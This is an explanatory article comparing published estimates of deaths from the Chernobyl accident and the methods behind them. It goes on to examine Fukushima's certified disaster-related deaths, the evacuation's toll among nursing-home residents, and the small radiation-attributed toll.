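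Critics of the short list argue that it misses people whom nobody studied properly. The historian Kate Brown told the BBC about women who sorted contaminated bales at a wool factory in Chernihiv in May 1986. Only ten of them still worked there when Brown visited. That is a good reason to trace the others, but it doesn't show how many died, because most would have retired or changed jobs after three decades. The BBC article also gives the wool's radiation as up to 30 sieverts an hour, which must be a mistake for a much smaller unit. At that rate the women would have received a fatal dose within minutes, but doctors found no radiation sickness among the public.

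A stronger argument for a longer list is that the accident could kill people without irradiating them. UNSCEAR accepts that the accident caused widespread anxiety and distress, which affected how much people drank and smoked, but it counts only the effects of radiation. If a clean-up worker drank heavily out of fear for his health and died of liver disease, his death could reasonably count towards the accident's toll, but UNSCEAR would exclude it. A Ukrainian commission might accept it under "other harmful factors", though its decision alone would not show whether he would have lived longer without the accident.

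## Chernobyl: estimates of future cancer deaths

Counts of the people who died at Chernobyl in 1986 differ by only one or two. Robert Gale, a doctor who helped treat them in Moscow, gives 32 in *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026), compared with UNSCEAR's 30. Estimates of eventual deaths from the radiation vary much more. Those based on radiation doses range from 4,000 to 60,000 cancer deaths, and one based on death rates is close to a million deaths from all causes.

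The lowest of these estimates came from the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight United Nations bodies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. In September 2005 it projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006 the WHO, a Forum member, projected up to 9,000 by including the other residents of the contaminated areas. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, April 2006), by a team led from the WHO's cancer research agency, projected 16,000 deaths across Europe. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006), commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament, projected 30,000 to 60,000 worldwide. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Gronlund, 2011), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, used newer dose estimates and projected about 27,000.

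Two sources used different methods and reached higher figures. Greenpeace (2006) predicted 93,000 fatal cancers, and also attributed about 200,000 deaths from all causes in the three worst-affected countries to the accident. In a 2009 book, the Russian environmental scientist Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors estimated that the accident had caused about 985,000 deaths worldwide by 2004.

| Estimate | People covered | Period | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Risk per sievert | Deaths |
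|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 most exposed | Lifetime | About 40,000 | About 10% | 4,000 |
| WHO | The same, plus other contaminated areas (about 6 million in all) | Lifetime | About 84,000 | About 11% | 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 570 million in Europe | To 2065 | About 335,000 | About 5% | 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) |
| Gronlund | Northern hemisphere | Lifetime | 465,000 | 5.7% | 27,000 (12,000 to 57,000) |
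| Fairlie and Sumner | World | To 2056 | 600,000 | 5% to 10% | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Greenpeace, cancer only | 2 billion | 70 years | Not used | Not used | 93,000 |
| Greenpeace, all causes | Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | 1990–2004 | Not used | Not used | About 200,000 |
| Yablokov, all causes | World | To 2004 | Not used | Not used | About 985,000 |

In the first three rows, the collective dose is the population multiplied by its average dose, and the risk per sievert is the number of deaths divided by the result. (For Europe, the dose includes a small addition for the years after 2005.)

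### How the population changes the result

Fairlie and Sumner took their collective dose from Burton Bennett, a former scientific secretary of UNSCEAR. Bennett had compared how much radioactive caesium fell on countries at different distances from the reactor. He used the pattern to estimate the fallout where nobody had measured it, and then converted fallout into doses. Over the whole northern hemisphere, the total was 600,000 person-sieverts. At the usual risk of 5% per sievert, that gives:

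600,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 30,000 deaths

Bennett placed 36% of the dose in the former Soviet Union, 53% in the rest of Europe and 11% elsewhere. An analyst who counted only the former Soviet Union would therefore project 10,800 deaths. The Forum's group was much smaller, at about 600,000 clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas, who received 66 millisieverts on average:

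600,000 people × 0.066 sieverts × 0.05 = 1,980 deaths

The projection has fallen from 30,000 deaths to about 2,000, although the assumed danger of a given dose is the same. The other 28,000 deaths would occur among people who each face a very small risk.

The Forum estimated 4,000 deaths rather than 2,000 because it assumed a higher risk per sievert. It expected 2,200 deaths among the 200,000 clean-up workers of 1986 and 1987, who had received about 100 millisieverts each, or 20,000 person-sieverts in total. That implies a risk of 11% per sievert. Fairlie and Sumner used 10% for their upper estimate of 60,000. The lowest and highest dose-based estimates therefore use almost the same risk, and the fifteenfold gap between them comes from the number of people counted. Fairlie and Sumner seem to have missed the Forum's higher risk figure, because they list the 4,000 as presumably based on 5%.

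The projected toll also depends on how many years of exposure are counted. People in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine received about a third of their dose in the first year and another third in the next nine, and will receive the rest by 2056, 70 years after the accident. An analyst who counted only the first year's dose would miss about two-thirds of the projected deaths. Fairlie and Sumner thought 300 years was a better period than 70, because caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. They also estimated that carbon-14 and other very long-lived materials would add 12,000 person-sieverts worldwide. At 5% per sievert, that is 600 more deaths, most of them among people not yet born.

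### Why the risk per sievert varies

The main evidence on radiation and cancer comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose risk of fatal cancer was about 10% to 12% per sievert. They received their doses almost instantly, whereas most people affected by Chernobyl received theirs over years. In experiments on animals and cells, radiation did less damage when the dose was spread over time. The International Commission on Radiological Protection therefore halves the risk, which gives the usual estimate of 5% per sievert.

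Other scientists make a smaller reduction or none. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, in its BEIR VII report, divided the risk by 1.5 for most cancers. Fairlie and Sumner calculated that this would mean about 40,000 deaths from Chernobyl. Without any reduction, the projection is 60,000.

Richard Garwin, an American physicist who supports nuclear power, had for years multiplied the same 600,000 person-sieverts by a risk of 4% and expected 24,000 deaths. In *The Real Toll Of Chernobyl Remains Hidden In Background Noise*, Garwin (2006) explained that he had raised the risk to 5.7% after the BEIR VII report. This increased his estimate to 34,200 deaths, though the dose was unchanged.

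Gronlund also used 5.7%, but with a smaller collective dose. In 1988, UNSCEAR had estimated 556,000 person-sieverts for Europe, including the Soviet Union, but by the time Gronlund wrote, newer UNSCEAR figures implied only 319,000. Gronlund added 64,000 for the rest of the northern hemisphere. Her total was 465,000, and the remaining 82,000 or so presumably belongs mostly to the clean-up workers. With that total, Fairlie and Sumner's range would have been about 23,000 to 47,000 deaths.

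The gap between Gronlund's 27,000 and the 16,000 of Cardis and colleagues also comes mostly from who is included. Cardis and colleagues left out the clean-up workers and everyone outside Europe. Gronlund's own figure for Europe without the workers was about 18,000.

Cardis and colleagues gave their estimate a 95% uncertainty interval of 6,700 to 38,000. It allows for errors in the doses, random variation in the data behind the risk models, and the difficulty of applying risks from one population to another with different cancer rates. It doesn't fully cover the possibility that the linear no-threshold model is wrong at very low doses. The interval includes Gronlund's figure and the bottom of Fairlie and Sumner's range, which it overlaps from 30,000 to 38,000.

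### How 4,000 became the total

The United Nations agencies announced the Forum's findings under the headline "Chernobyl: the true scale of the accident" and promised "definitive answers". According to the first sentence of the news release, which is still on the WHO's website, "a total of up to 4000 people could eventually die" of radiation exposure. This estimate covered only about 600,000 people, a limit that appears much further down in the release. The agencies mentioned the five million residents of contaminated areas but gave no number of deaths for them or for the rest of Europe.

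They had a figure for the contaminated areas. In the Forum's own health report, a table reproduced by Fairlie and Sumner lists four groups:

- 2,200 deaths among the clean-up workers of 1986 and 1987
- 160 among evacuees
- 1,600 among residents of the most contaminated areas
- 4,970 among residents of other contaminated areas

The first three add up to 3,960, or roughly 4,000, and all four to 8,930. Fairlie and Sumner called publicizing only the smaller total a "manipulative use of data" at the least.

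The shorter report that accompanied the release did mention the fourth group, but it gave the expected deaths as a percentage, which made their number hard to see. The Forum expected cancer deaths among these five million people to rise by less than 1%. Gronlund pointed out that about a million of them would die of cancer anyway, so an increase of just under 1% could mean almost 10,000 more deaths.

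The number came from a 1996 paper with seven authors, according to Scientific American's *Contentious Calculation* (2006), although the agencies presented it as new and credited a team of more than 100 scientists. The lead author, Elisabeth Cardis, told the magazine that the paper "was never meant to make the headlines of the newspapers 10 years later". The Forum's wording also varied. The Health Physics Society, an American professional body, quotes a Forum passage with "up to several thousand fatal cancers", while the version Gronlund quotes has "up to four thousand".

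Greenpeace objected the same day, in *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* (2005), that the conclusions did not match the reports behind them. By the following April, the WHO had published its figure of 9,000. In *Chernobyl's death toll*, Edwards (2006) reports that Zhanat Carr, a WHO radiation scientist, called the release and the report behind it a "political communication tool" that might not have been the best approach scientifically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also promotes nuclear power, had wanted to counter much higher claims, and a spokeswoman defended the lower number as a "bold action".

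Garwin speculated that money played a part. If each death cost a million dollars, 34,200 deaths would create a liability of about $34 billion, compared with $4 billion for 4,000 deaths. The governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were also paying benefits to millions of people.

Making a separate projection for the most exposed people was reasonable, because the evidence is stronger at higher doses. Calling the result a total was a mistake, and others repeated it. The Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die* gives about 4,000 as the total number of actual and expected deaths. The Irish Times' *Chernobyl toll underestimated* (2006) reports the IAEA's estimate as 4,000 people who had already died, although nearly all of those deaths were still projections.

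### Greenpeace's estimates

The 93,000 figure came from M. V. Malko, a scientist at the National Academy of Sciences of Belarus. Malko extrapolated to other countries from cancer statistics in Belarus, where doctors were recording more cases than before the accident. *Gesundheitsreport 20 Jahre nach der Reaktorkatastrophe von Tschernobyl* ("Health report 20 years after the Chernobyl reactor disaster"), the German summary of Greenpeace's report (Yablokov, Labunska and Blokov, 2006), gives Malko's range as 46,000 to 150,000 deaths.

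Dividing 93,000 deaths by Bennett's 600,000 person-sieverts gives a risk of about 16% per sievert, somewhat higher than Fairlie and Sumner's upper figure. The estimate's weakness is its assumption that the accident caused the rise in recorded cancers. Cardis and colleagues found that rates of cancers other than thyroid cancer had been rising across Europe since before 1986. The rise seemed steeper in the most contaminated regions, but they attributed this mainly to better diagnosis and registration.

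Greenpeace's regional figures are less clear than its summary suggests. Cancer cases in Belarus rose by 40% between 1990 and 2000. They rose by 52% in the heavily contaminated Gomel region, compared with 33% in Brest and 32% in Mogilev, both of which the summary describes as less contaminated. But Yablokov's later book lists Mogilev as one of the two most contaminated regions in the country. If so, one of the most contaminated regions had the smallest of the three increases.

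The IAEA's experts dismissed the Greenpeace study as an attempt to get accurate results from unsound science. They also noted that Soviet records were poor and that many clean-up workers wore no dosimeter. That is a problem for the Forum's projection too, since over half of its 4,000 projected deaths were among clean-up workers.

Greenpeace based its second estimate on general mortality rather than cancer deaths. Researchers led by V. V. Khudoley had compared six contaminated Russian provinces with six less contaminated ones nearby. After adjusting for age, they found about 60,400 extra deaths in the contaminated provinces between 1990 and 2004 (95% confidence interval 54,880 to 65,920). Applying a similar rate to the contaminated parts of Belarus and Ukraine brought the total to around 200,000.

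### Yablokov's estimate of 985,000

Yablokov started from the same Russian comparison. He argued that projections based on cancer alone miss most of the harm, because radiation can also cause fatal heart disease and other illnesses. In his view, it is better to measure extra deaths from every cause in a contaminated area and extend the result to other places.

The calculation begins with a rate of 34 extra deaths per 1,000 people over 15 years. The contaminated areas of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine account for 212,000 deaths, and Yablokov added 25,500 for clean-up workers and evacuees living elsewhere. He assumed that the rate was half as high, 17 per 1,000, for 10 million people in the more contaminated parts of the rest of Europe. For another 150 million Europeans, and for 190 million people outside Europe, he assumed 1.7 per 1,000. The total is:

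237,500 + 170,000 + 255,000 + 323,000 = 985,500 deaths

About three-quarters of these deaths depend on the rates of 17 and 1.7, which Yablokov assumed rather than measured. These rates are high for the doses people received. People outside Europe received about 65,000 person-sieverts in all, so 323,000 deaths among them would mean about five deaths per person-sievert, compared with the usual estimates of 0.05 to 0.1.

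The starting rate of 34 per 1,000 is doubtful too. Khudoley and colleagues found the 60,400 extra deaths among all 7.4 million people in the six provinces, which is about eight per 1,000. The rate is 34 only if all the extra deaths occurred among the 1.8 million residents of contaminated territory. That would follow if radiation had caused every one of them, but the comparison was supposed to test whether radiation caused extra deaths.

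Yablokov's summary also doesn't match his calculation. In the summary he attributes 3.8% to 4% of all *deaths* in the contaminated territories to Chernobyl, but in the calculation he applies a similar percentage to all *people* there. At the provinces' death rate of roughly 18 per 1,000 a year, about 270 of every 1,000 people would die in 15 years, and 4% of those deaths is about 11. Starting from 11 per 1,000 instead of the 34 in his calculation would cut the worldwide total by two-thirds.

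Reviewers concentrated on other possible causes of death. Mortality rose steeply across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, and IEEE Spectrum's *One Million Chernobyl Fatalities?* objected that any such estimate would have to separate the accident's effects from that general collapse in public health. Yablokov responded by comparing places with similar economies and populations. In Belarus, age-adjusted death rates rose by 60% in Gomel between 1985 and 2001, and by 37% to 43% in two less contaminated provinces. Local fallout therefore did not cause most of Gomel's increase. Radiation could explain the remaining difference, but the accident also disrupted farming and forced people to move, so Gomel's economy was no longer comparable.

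Gronlund thought the estimate of 4,000 far too low but also discounted the book. It draws on about 1,000 titles, mostly in Slavic languages, and Gronlund found it difficult to tell how the book combined them. The book acknowledges that some of its data did not follow "Western scientific protocols" but argues that nobody could now collect better data. A reviewer quoted in Atomic Insights' *Devastating review of Yablokov's Chernobyl* complained that the book did not separate scientific evidence from hasty impressions.

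The death rates of clean-up workers are an example. Yablokov cites data from the official Russian register in which the workers' death rates were 12% to 22% *below* those of the general population, as well as a study in which they were 1.4 to 2.3 times as high. He concludes that the workers' mortality was above normal without explaining why the second result is more reliable. (The workers were mostly healthy young men, so a rate somewhat below average doesn't prove that they were unharmed.)

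Yablokov was right that many Western scientists could not read much of the research. Fairlie and Sumner made the same complaint and asked for more translations. But translating all of it would not show that the assumed 1.7 deaths per 1,000 people living thousands of kilometres away had occurred.

### Whether to project deaths at all

UNSCEAR no longer projects absolute numbers of deaths among people who received low doses. It declined to do so in its 2011 report on Chernobyl because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable. It has since advised more generally against multiplying very low doses by large populations when the added doses are no higher than natural background radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection likewise considers collective dose useful for comparing safety measures, but not for predicting cancer deaths from trivial doses.

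Over the first 20 years, the average European received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl and about 20 from natural sources. If the assumed risk at 0.5 millisieverts is wrong, the error applies to 570 million people, and the European projection could be far too high or too low. As with Windscale, researchers could not detect the error from cancer statistics. Cardis and colleagues expected several hundred million cancer cases in Europe by 2065 from other causes, compared with 41,000 from Chernobyl.

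In *Chernobyl nuclear-meltdown consequences*, DeVolpi (2016) argues that projecting deaths by adding up tiny radiation doses is a fallacy. DeVolpi's analogy is that a person who swallows 400 aspirins at once may die, but if 400 people take one each, nobody dies.

Garwin argued the other side with an analogy in which a thief takes one cent from each of 300 million Americans. No victim notices, but the thief gets $3 million. Each analogy assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether radiation has a dose below which it does no harm. Aspirin does have such a dose, but every stolen cent is a loss.

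In *Chernobyl – how many died?* (2014), the environmental writer Jim Green argued that the toll can only be estimated from collective dose. He noted that UNSCEAR itself was a member of the Forum, which had used this method to arrive at 4,000. Green thought the only defensible positions were to give an estimate based on collective dose or to admit that the long-term toll is unknown. In his view, giving only the 50 or so confirmed deaths treated an uncertain risk as zero.

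That is a fair criticism of people who use UNSCEAR's caution as evidence that nobody else will die. It is less persuasive against UNSCEAR itself, because a method can be the only one available and still be unreliable. The Forum's use of the method was also easier to defend than applying it to the whole world. The 600,000 people the Forum considered had an average dose of 66 millisieverts, which is within the range where researchers have found more cancer in other exposed groups.

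In *How Many People Died (or Will Die) From Chernobyl?*, David Brenner, a radiation scientist at Columbia University, told Mooney that the danger to a particular person can be "almost none" while the number of cancers in a whole population is "thousands". Brenner said the best available science could not rule out including everyone who received a very low dose.

Anyone who accepts the linear no-threshold model has to accept that natural radiation kills people too. British scientists calculated that background radiation of 2.6 millisieverts a year leads to about 6,000 to 7,000 cancer deaths annually in the United Kingdom:

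55 million people × 0.0026 sieverts × 0.05 = 7,150 deaths

Fairlie and Sumner accept this and argue that officials should not use background radiation to make Chernobyl look harmless. People cannot avoid most natural radiation, but they can decide how to run a reactor. A sceptic could use the same result to argue that the model must exaggerate. Neither side can check the result, because no comparable population lives without background radiation.

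### Evidence on low doses

Among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the extra cancer risk appears to rise in proportion to dose even between 0 and 150 millisieverts. There is also a biological argument for the linear model. A single particle or ray can damage the DNA of a cell it passes through, and at low doses the number of cells hit rises in proportion to the dose. The BEIR VII committee concluded that the risk probably continues in a straight line down to the smallest doses, but that the true risk there could be higher or lower.

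Studies of nuclear workers are closer to the conditions at Chernobyl, because the workers received small doses over many years. The largest is INWORKS, in which David Richardson and colleagues followed about 310,000 workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023 they reported that the rate of death from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). If one person in five would otherwise die of cancer, that increase means roughly ten extra deaths per 100 people exposed to one gray. This is close to the 10% per sievert used in the estimates of 4,000 and 60,000 deaths, and about twice the usual 5%.

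Richardson and colleagues also found no sign that the risk per unit of dose fell at lower doses. Among workers who received less than 100 milligray, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, though less precise. These results are evidence against halving the risk estimate for slow exposure. The study had little direct information on smoking, but the result changed only modestly when the researchers excluded lung cancer. The study still can't show the effect of a dose as low as half a millisievert.

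Chernobyl also exposed people differently from the bombs or most nuclear work. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* describes how residents of the contaminated areas received radiation both from outside the body and from materials they had eaten or inhaled. Fairlie and Sumner estimate that these internal doses are uncertain by a factor of two in the best cases and ten or more in the worst.

Direct follow-up of exposed people has not settled the question. *Cancers after Chornobyl* covers 360,700 people in contaminated parts of Ukraine, whose external dose averaged 22.4 millisieverts. It reports 450 thyroid cancers, compared with about 348 expected, but no overall excess among the 26,979 cancers registered. At the BEIR VII rate of about 11 cancer cases per 100 person-sieverts, radiation would cause roughly 900 cases over the group's lifetime. Even if all of them had appeared by 2016, they would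 have added about 3% to the total, and small differences in smoking or registration could hide an increase of that size.

Cancers caused by Chernobyl are harder to detect outside the former Soviet Union, where doses were lower. Sweden received about 5% of the caesium-137 released, but *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden before and after the Chernobyl nuclear power* acknowledges a dispute over whether any study there could detect the resulting cancers.

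In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, and wrote in the order that such models lack a sound scientific basis. The order was about regulating reactors, but a change of model would also greatly change the estimates for Chernobyl. If doses below 10 millisieverts did no harm, almost all the deaths projected outside the former Soviet Union would disappear from the estimates, and the toll would be close to the Forum's figure for the 600,000 most exposed people.

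## Fukushima: deaths from the evacuation

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in northeastern Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 165,000 people left their homes. Local panels have since certified that 2,350 people in Fukushima Prefecture died of the disaster's indirect effects, such as the strain of moving while seriously ill. As far as anyone knows, radiation has killed far fewer. Japan's labour ministry first accepted radiation as the cause of a worker's death in 2018. A toll for the nuclear accident can therefore be close to zero or above 2,000, depending on whether it includes deaths caused by the response.

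### The evacuation

On March 12 the government ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave and told people living 20 to 30 km away to stay indoors. On April 22 it extended the evacuation to places further out where residents would otherwise receive 20 millisieverts or more in a year. Everyone in eight towns and villages had to leave, and the mayor of a ninth ordered everyone out as well, according to *Mass evacuation and increases in long-term care benefits*. The nine places had 78,768 residents, a quarter of them aged 65 or over.

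Hospitals in the zone had no plan for a release of radioactive material on this scale. *Symposium on evacuation and shelter-in-place strategies in nuclear disasters* (Matsumoto, Sawano and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 patients from three hospitals died immediately after the evacuation and 17 more within three months. The nursing homes in the city of Minamisoma lay outside the compulsory zone, but they also moved all their residents within about two weeks, because food, fuel and medicines were running short and people feared the radiation.

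### How panels certify a death

Japan counts indirect deaths from disasters because municipalities pay condolence money to the bereaved families. The payment system dates from floods in 1967 and has covered indirect deaths as well as direct ones since the Kobe earthquake of 1995. A family receives 5 million yen if the person who died was the main breadwinner and 2.5 million yen otherwise, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026).

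The family has to apply, with an account of what happened and medical records that trace the illness. The municipality sends the application to a panel of doctors and lawyers, sometimes with academics, social workers or local officials. Nobody investigates a death unless someone applies, so a widower who lived alone and died in temporary housing may never be counted. Yamamura, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Disaster-related deaths*, add that the paperwork deters some families, and that medical records may no longer exist when a death comes years after the disaster.

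The national government did not define a disaster-related death until April 2019. The definition covers deaths from injuries the disaster made worse and from illnesses brought on by the physical burden of evacuation, including suicides that follow mental illness. But a death counts only if a municipality has recognized the disaster as its cause. The test is an "adequate causal relationship", which the definition leaves the panels to interpret.

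Some panels interpret it generously. The Cabinet Office's *Casebook of Disaster-Related Deaths*, which summarizes decisions from several disasters, includes the case of a man in his fifties with a heart condition. Floodwater had cut the roads, and he spent the night unable to reach his children, one of whom had severe stomach pain. He died at home the next morning, and the panel inferred that worry had aggravated his heart disease. In another case, a woman in her nineties died two days after a flood hit her hospital. The panel recognized her death as disaster-related partly because it could not rule out that poor care had shortened her life. A pathologist would probably not have listed either death as confirmed.

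Japan still has no national standard. A Cabinet Office official told Jiji Press that fixed criteria could "impede flexible judgment on the front lines". Miyamoto, who has sat on the panel for Iwate Prefecture since November 2011, writes in *On Disaster-Related Deaths* that the lack of a standard is the hardest part of the work.

Before 2011, panels commonly used a rule of thumb from the city of Nagaoka, which had to judge such deaths after an earthquake in 2004. Under this rule, panels leaned towards certifying early deaths, became less inclined to certify as time passed, and presumed that a death more than six months after the disaster was unrelated to it. That presumption made sense for people who had returned home or settled elsewhere by then, but many people around Fukushima were still moving between shelters, relatives' houses and temporary housing.

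Minamisoma therefore wrote more generous rules. Under the city's certification criteria, a death within one month counts as disaster-related unless there is evidence against it, and a death between one and 18 months is "highly likely" to be related. After that, the panel judges each case if the person was still living as an evacuee. The link to the disaster counts as weaker if the illness began after the person's life had become stable, if the patient recovered enough to leave hospital before getting worse again, or if a doctor made an obvious mistake. For a frail old person, the panel must consider whether the illness would have taken the same course without the disaster. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office reprinted these criteria in a new casebook for other municipalities.

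Even so, late deaths are hard to certify. Among the cases in the earlier casebook, panels accepted 22 of the 27 deaths that occurred within a week of a disaster, but only six of the 30 that occurred more than three years later. (The casebook is not a random sample, and many of the late cases concern the 2011 disaster.)

### From 573 deaths to 2,350

In February 2012, 13 municipalities around the plant had certified 573 deaths and were still considering 29 more, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *573 deaths ‘related to nuclear crisis’*. By November 30, 2013, the figure for the whole prefecture was 1,605. UPI, citing the newspaper The Mainichi, reported that this had just passed the 1,603 people whom the earthquake and tsunami had killed there directly. An official in the evacuated town of Tomioka said that causes of death were becoming more varied and harder to judge.

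By the end of 2025, Japan had recorded 2,350 disaster-related deaths in Fukushima and 3,810 nationwide, according to the Reconstruction Agency's *Number of Disaster-Related Deaths in the Great East Japan Earthquake* (2026). Nearly all the deaths outside Fukushima were in Iwate and Miyagi, the two prefectures to the north where the tsunami did most of its damage.

| Time of death after the disaster | Fukushima | Iwate and Miyagi |
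|---|---|---|
| Within 1 month | 381 | 795 |
| 1 to 3 months | 338 | 342 |
| 3 to 6 months | 324 | 141 |
| 6 to 12 months | 368 | 69 |
| 1 to 3 years | 593 | 47 |
| More than 3 years | 346 | 10 |
| Total | 2,350 | 1,404 |

More than half of the deaths in Fukushima (1,307) occurred after the first six months, compared with 9% in Iwate and Miyagi. If Fukushima's panels had applied the Nagaoka rule strictly, they would have certified at most 1,043 deaths.

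The count rose for two reasons, because people kept dying and because panels kept certifying earlier deaths. Families and panels eventually established that 1,411 people in Fukushima had died of indirect effects by March 10, 2012, about the time when newspapers were reporting 573. So roughly 840 of the deaths that later joined the count had already happened, and about 940 came afterwards. (The comparison is slightly uneven because the 573 covers only 13 municipalities, but these now account for 97% of the prefecture's total.)

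The count has almost stopped rising. Officials added only two deaths in 2025, both in Fukushima. One person had died in the first year after the disaster and the other in the eleventh.

### Separating the nuclear accident from the earthquake and tsunami

The figure of 2,350 includes deaths linked to any part of the disaster, not only the nuclear accident. UPI overlooked this in 2013 when it described the 1,605 deaths as indirect deaths from the plant's meltdown. The condolence payment is for the whole disaster, so a panel has no reason to decide which part of it was to blame. Minamisoma's criteria define "the disaster" as the earthquake and the nuclear accident together. If the tsunami destroyed a woman's house, the evacuation order closed her hospital, and she died of pneumonia in a school gymnasium, her family receives the same payment whichever of these contributed most to her death.

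A government review in 2012 came closest to separating the effects of the evacuation from those of the earthquake and tsunami. Officials read the files on 734 deaths in Fukushima and 529 in Iwate and Miyagi, and noted every likely contributing cause. Exhaustion during the journey to a shelter or other refuge contributed to 380 deaths in Fukushima, just over half, compared with 21 in Iwate and Miyagi, or 4%. The stress of the earthquake and tsunami contributed to 38 deaths in Fukushima and 112 in the other two prefectures.

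Tanaka, in *Prolonged Living as a Refugee*, found that disaster-related deaths outnumbered the dead and missing from the disaster itself in exactly the areas under evacuation orders. The nine completely evacuated towns and villages have 1,573 certified deaths, or about one for every 50 residents. Soma and Shinchi, further north on the coast, had serious tsunami damage but have 38 certified deaths between them.

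Deaths in Iwate and Miyagi allow a rough estimate of how many disaster-related deaths Fukushima would have had without the meltdowns. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed about 14,400 people outside Fukushima, nearly all of them in these two prefectures, which had about one disaster-related death for every ten direct deaths. At the same ratio, Fukushima's 1,603 direct deaths would have led to about 160 disaster-related deaths, which leaves nearly 2,200 attributable to the nuclear accident.

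That is probably too many, because Fukushima's panels may have accepted late deaths that other panels would have refused. Counting only deaths in the first six months in all three prefectures reduces this problem and gives about 900 deaths from the nuclear accident (1,043 minus about 140). But that figure leaves out anyone the evacuation killed after six months. The nuclear accident therefore probably caused between 900 and 2,200 deaths, provided that panels were right about most of the individual deaths.

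### Studies of the people who died

Minamisoma is the only municipality whose detailed records researchers have been able to analyse. In *Features of causes of indirect certified disaster-related death*, Uchi, Sawano and colleagues (2024) examined all 520 deaths that the city certified as disaster-related between September 2011 and February 2021. Diseases of the heart and circulation caused 27.7% of them, respiratory diseases 25.0% and cancers 15.4%. Suicide was the leading cause among younger people. Uchi and colleagues suggest that the cancer deaths reflect delays in diagnosis and treatment during the evacuation.

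The study describes the cases the panel accepted, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the panel was right. Heart disease, pneumonia and cancer also kill most old people in places with no disaster. To find out whether the evacuation raised the number of deaths, researchers had to look at everyone at risk, which was easiest in nursing homes.

Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, used the records of 715 people who had lived in five Minamisoma nursing homes at some point since 2006. Before the earthquake, about 15 residents died per 100 person-years. Afterwards the rate was about 40, or 2.68 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.04 to 3.49). Of the 328 people in the homes on the day of the earthquake, 75 had died by the end of the study, most of a year after the earthquake.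 At the old rate, about 28 would have died, so there were about 47 excess deaths.

In one home, the death rate was almost four times as high as before the evacuation, while in another it did not rise at all. The second was a rehabilitation home that had its own medical service and help from the government, and it moved its residents only once, to a place that could look after them fairly well. Three of the other homes left without government support, and their residents arrived to find only thin mattresses on the floor and had no medical supplies for three days. The distance residents travelled made no measurable difference to the death rate.

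Nomura and colleagues had no group of residents who stayed put, so they couldn't tell how many of the extra deaths came from the earthquake rather than the move. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation... Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, compared three evacuated nursing homes in Minamisoma with two in Soma that had not evacuated. Using lines fitted to the data, they estimated that the share of residents who died rose from 3% in a normal 90 days to about 21% in the 90 days after the disaster in the Minamisoma homes, and from about 3% to 8% in the Soma homes.

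So mortality increased even where nobody moved. If mortality in the Minamisoma homes would otherwise have risen as much as in Soma's, by about 5 percentage points, the evacuation accounts for the other 14 points, or about 27 deaths among the 191 residents. Roughly a quarter of the extra deaths would then have happened anyway, perhaps because of cold, shock or interrupted care. A larger study of 1,215 care-home residents, summarized in *Public health after a nuclear disaster*, found that evacuees were 3.37 times as likely to die as residents who were not evacuated (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 6.81).

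These results are strong evidence that the evacuation killed frail people in its first weeks. They provide much less evidence about the 1,307 certified deaths that came after six months, many among people who had lived at home before the disaster.

*Changes in long-term life expectancy and years of life lost* (2025) covers 276,314 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture between 2006 and 2018. Life expectancy rose for both men and women from 2006–10 to 2012–15, and again in 2016–18. The first increase was larger in areas with evacuation zones than in areas without them.

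But the study leaves out 2011, when between 1,043 and 1,411 of the certified deaths occurred. In the four years from March 2012, certified deaths averaged about 200 a year, or 1% of the roughly 21,000 annual deaths in the prefecture. An addition that small would hardly slow a general rise in life expectancy, so the study is compatible with every certified death being real. It is evidence against any claim that the disaster caused a large, lasting rise in mortality that the panels missed.

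### Deaths from radiation

Yasumura (2025), in *Offsite Consequences of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, writes that none of the disaster-related deaths in the prefecture are attributable to radiation. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that evaluated Chernobyl, concluded in 2021 that nobody had documented any harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation from the accident. It also did not expect any future rise in cancer to be large enough to detect.

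The main reason is that the doses were low. Fukushima Medical University asked all 2.06 million people in the prefecture where they had been during the first four months, and estimated their external doses from the answers. About 467,000 replied, and 99.8% of them had received less than 5 millisieverts. Even if every resident had received the full 5 millisieverts, the usual risk of 5% per sievert would give:

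2,060,000 people × 0.005 sieverts × 0.05 = 515 deaths

The true figure for those months should be well below that, though this calculation leaves out later exposure and radiation from food and inhaled dust.

As at Chernobyl, screening has found many thyroid cancers, with 316 confirmed or suspected cases by July 2023 among about 300,000 people who were 18 or younger at the time of the accident. A prefectural committee found no significant association between radiation dose and cancer, and Yasumura thinks ultrasound is probably detecting tumors that would never have caused illness.

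The man whose death the labour ministry accepted in September 2018 was in his fifties. He had measured radiation at the plant after the meltdowns and later developed lung cancer. His recorded dose over a long career at several nuclear plants was about 195 millisieverts, including about 74 received after the accident. His case met the ministry's guideline for lung cancer, which requires a total dose of at least 100 millisieverts and at least five years between first exposure and illness.

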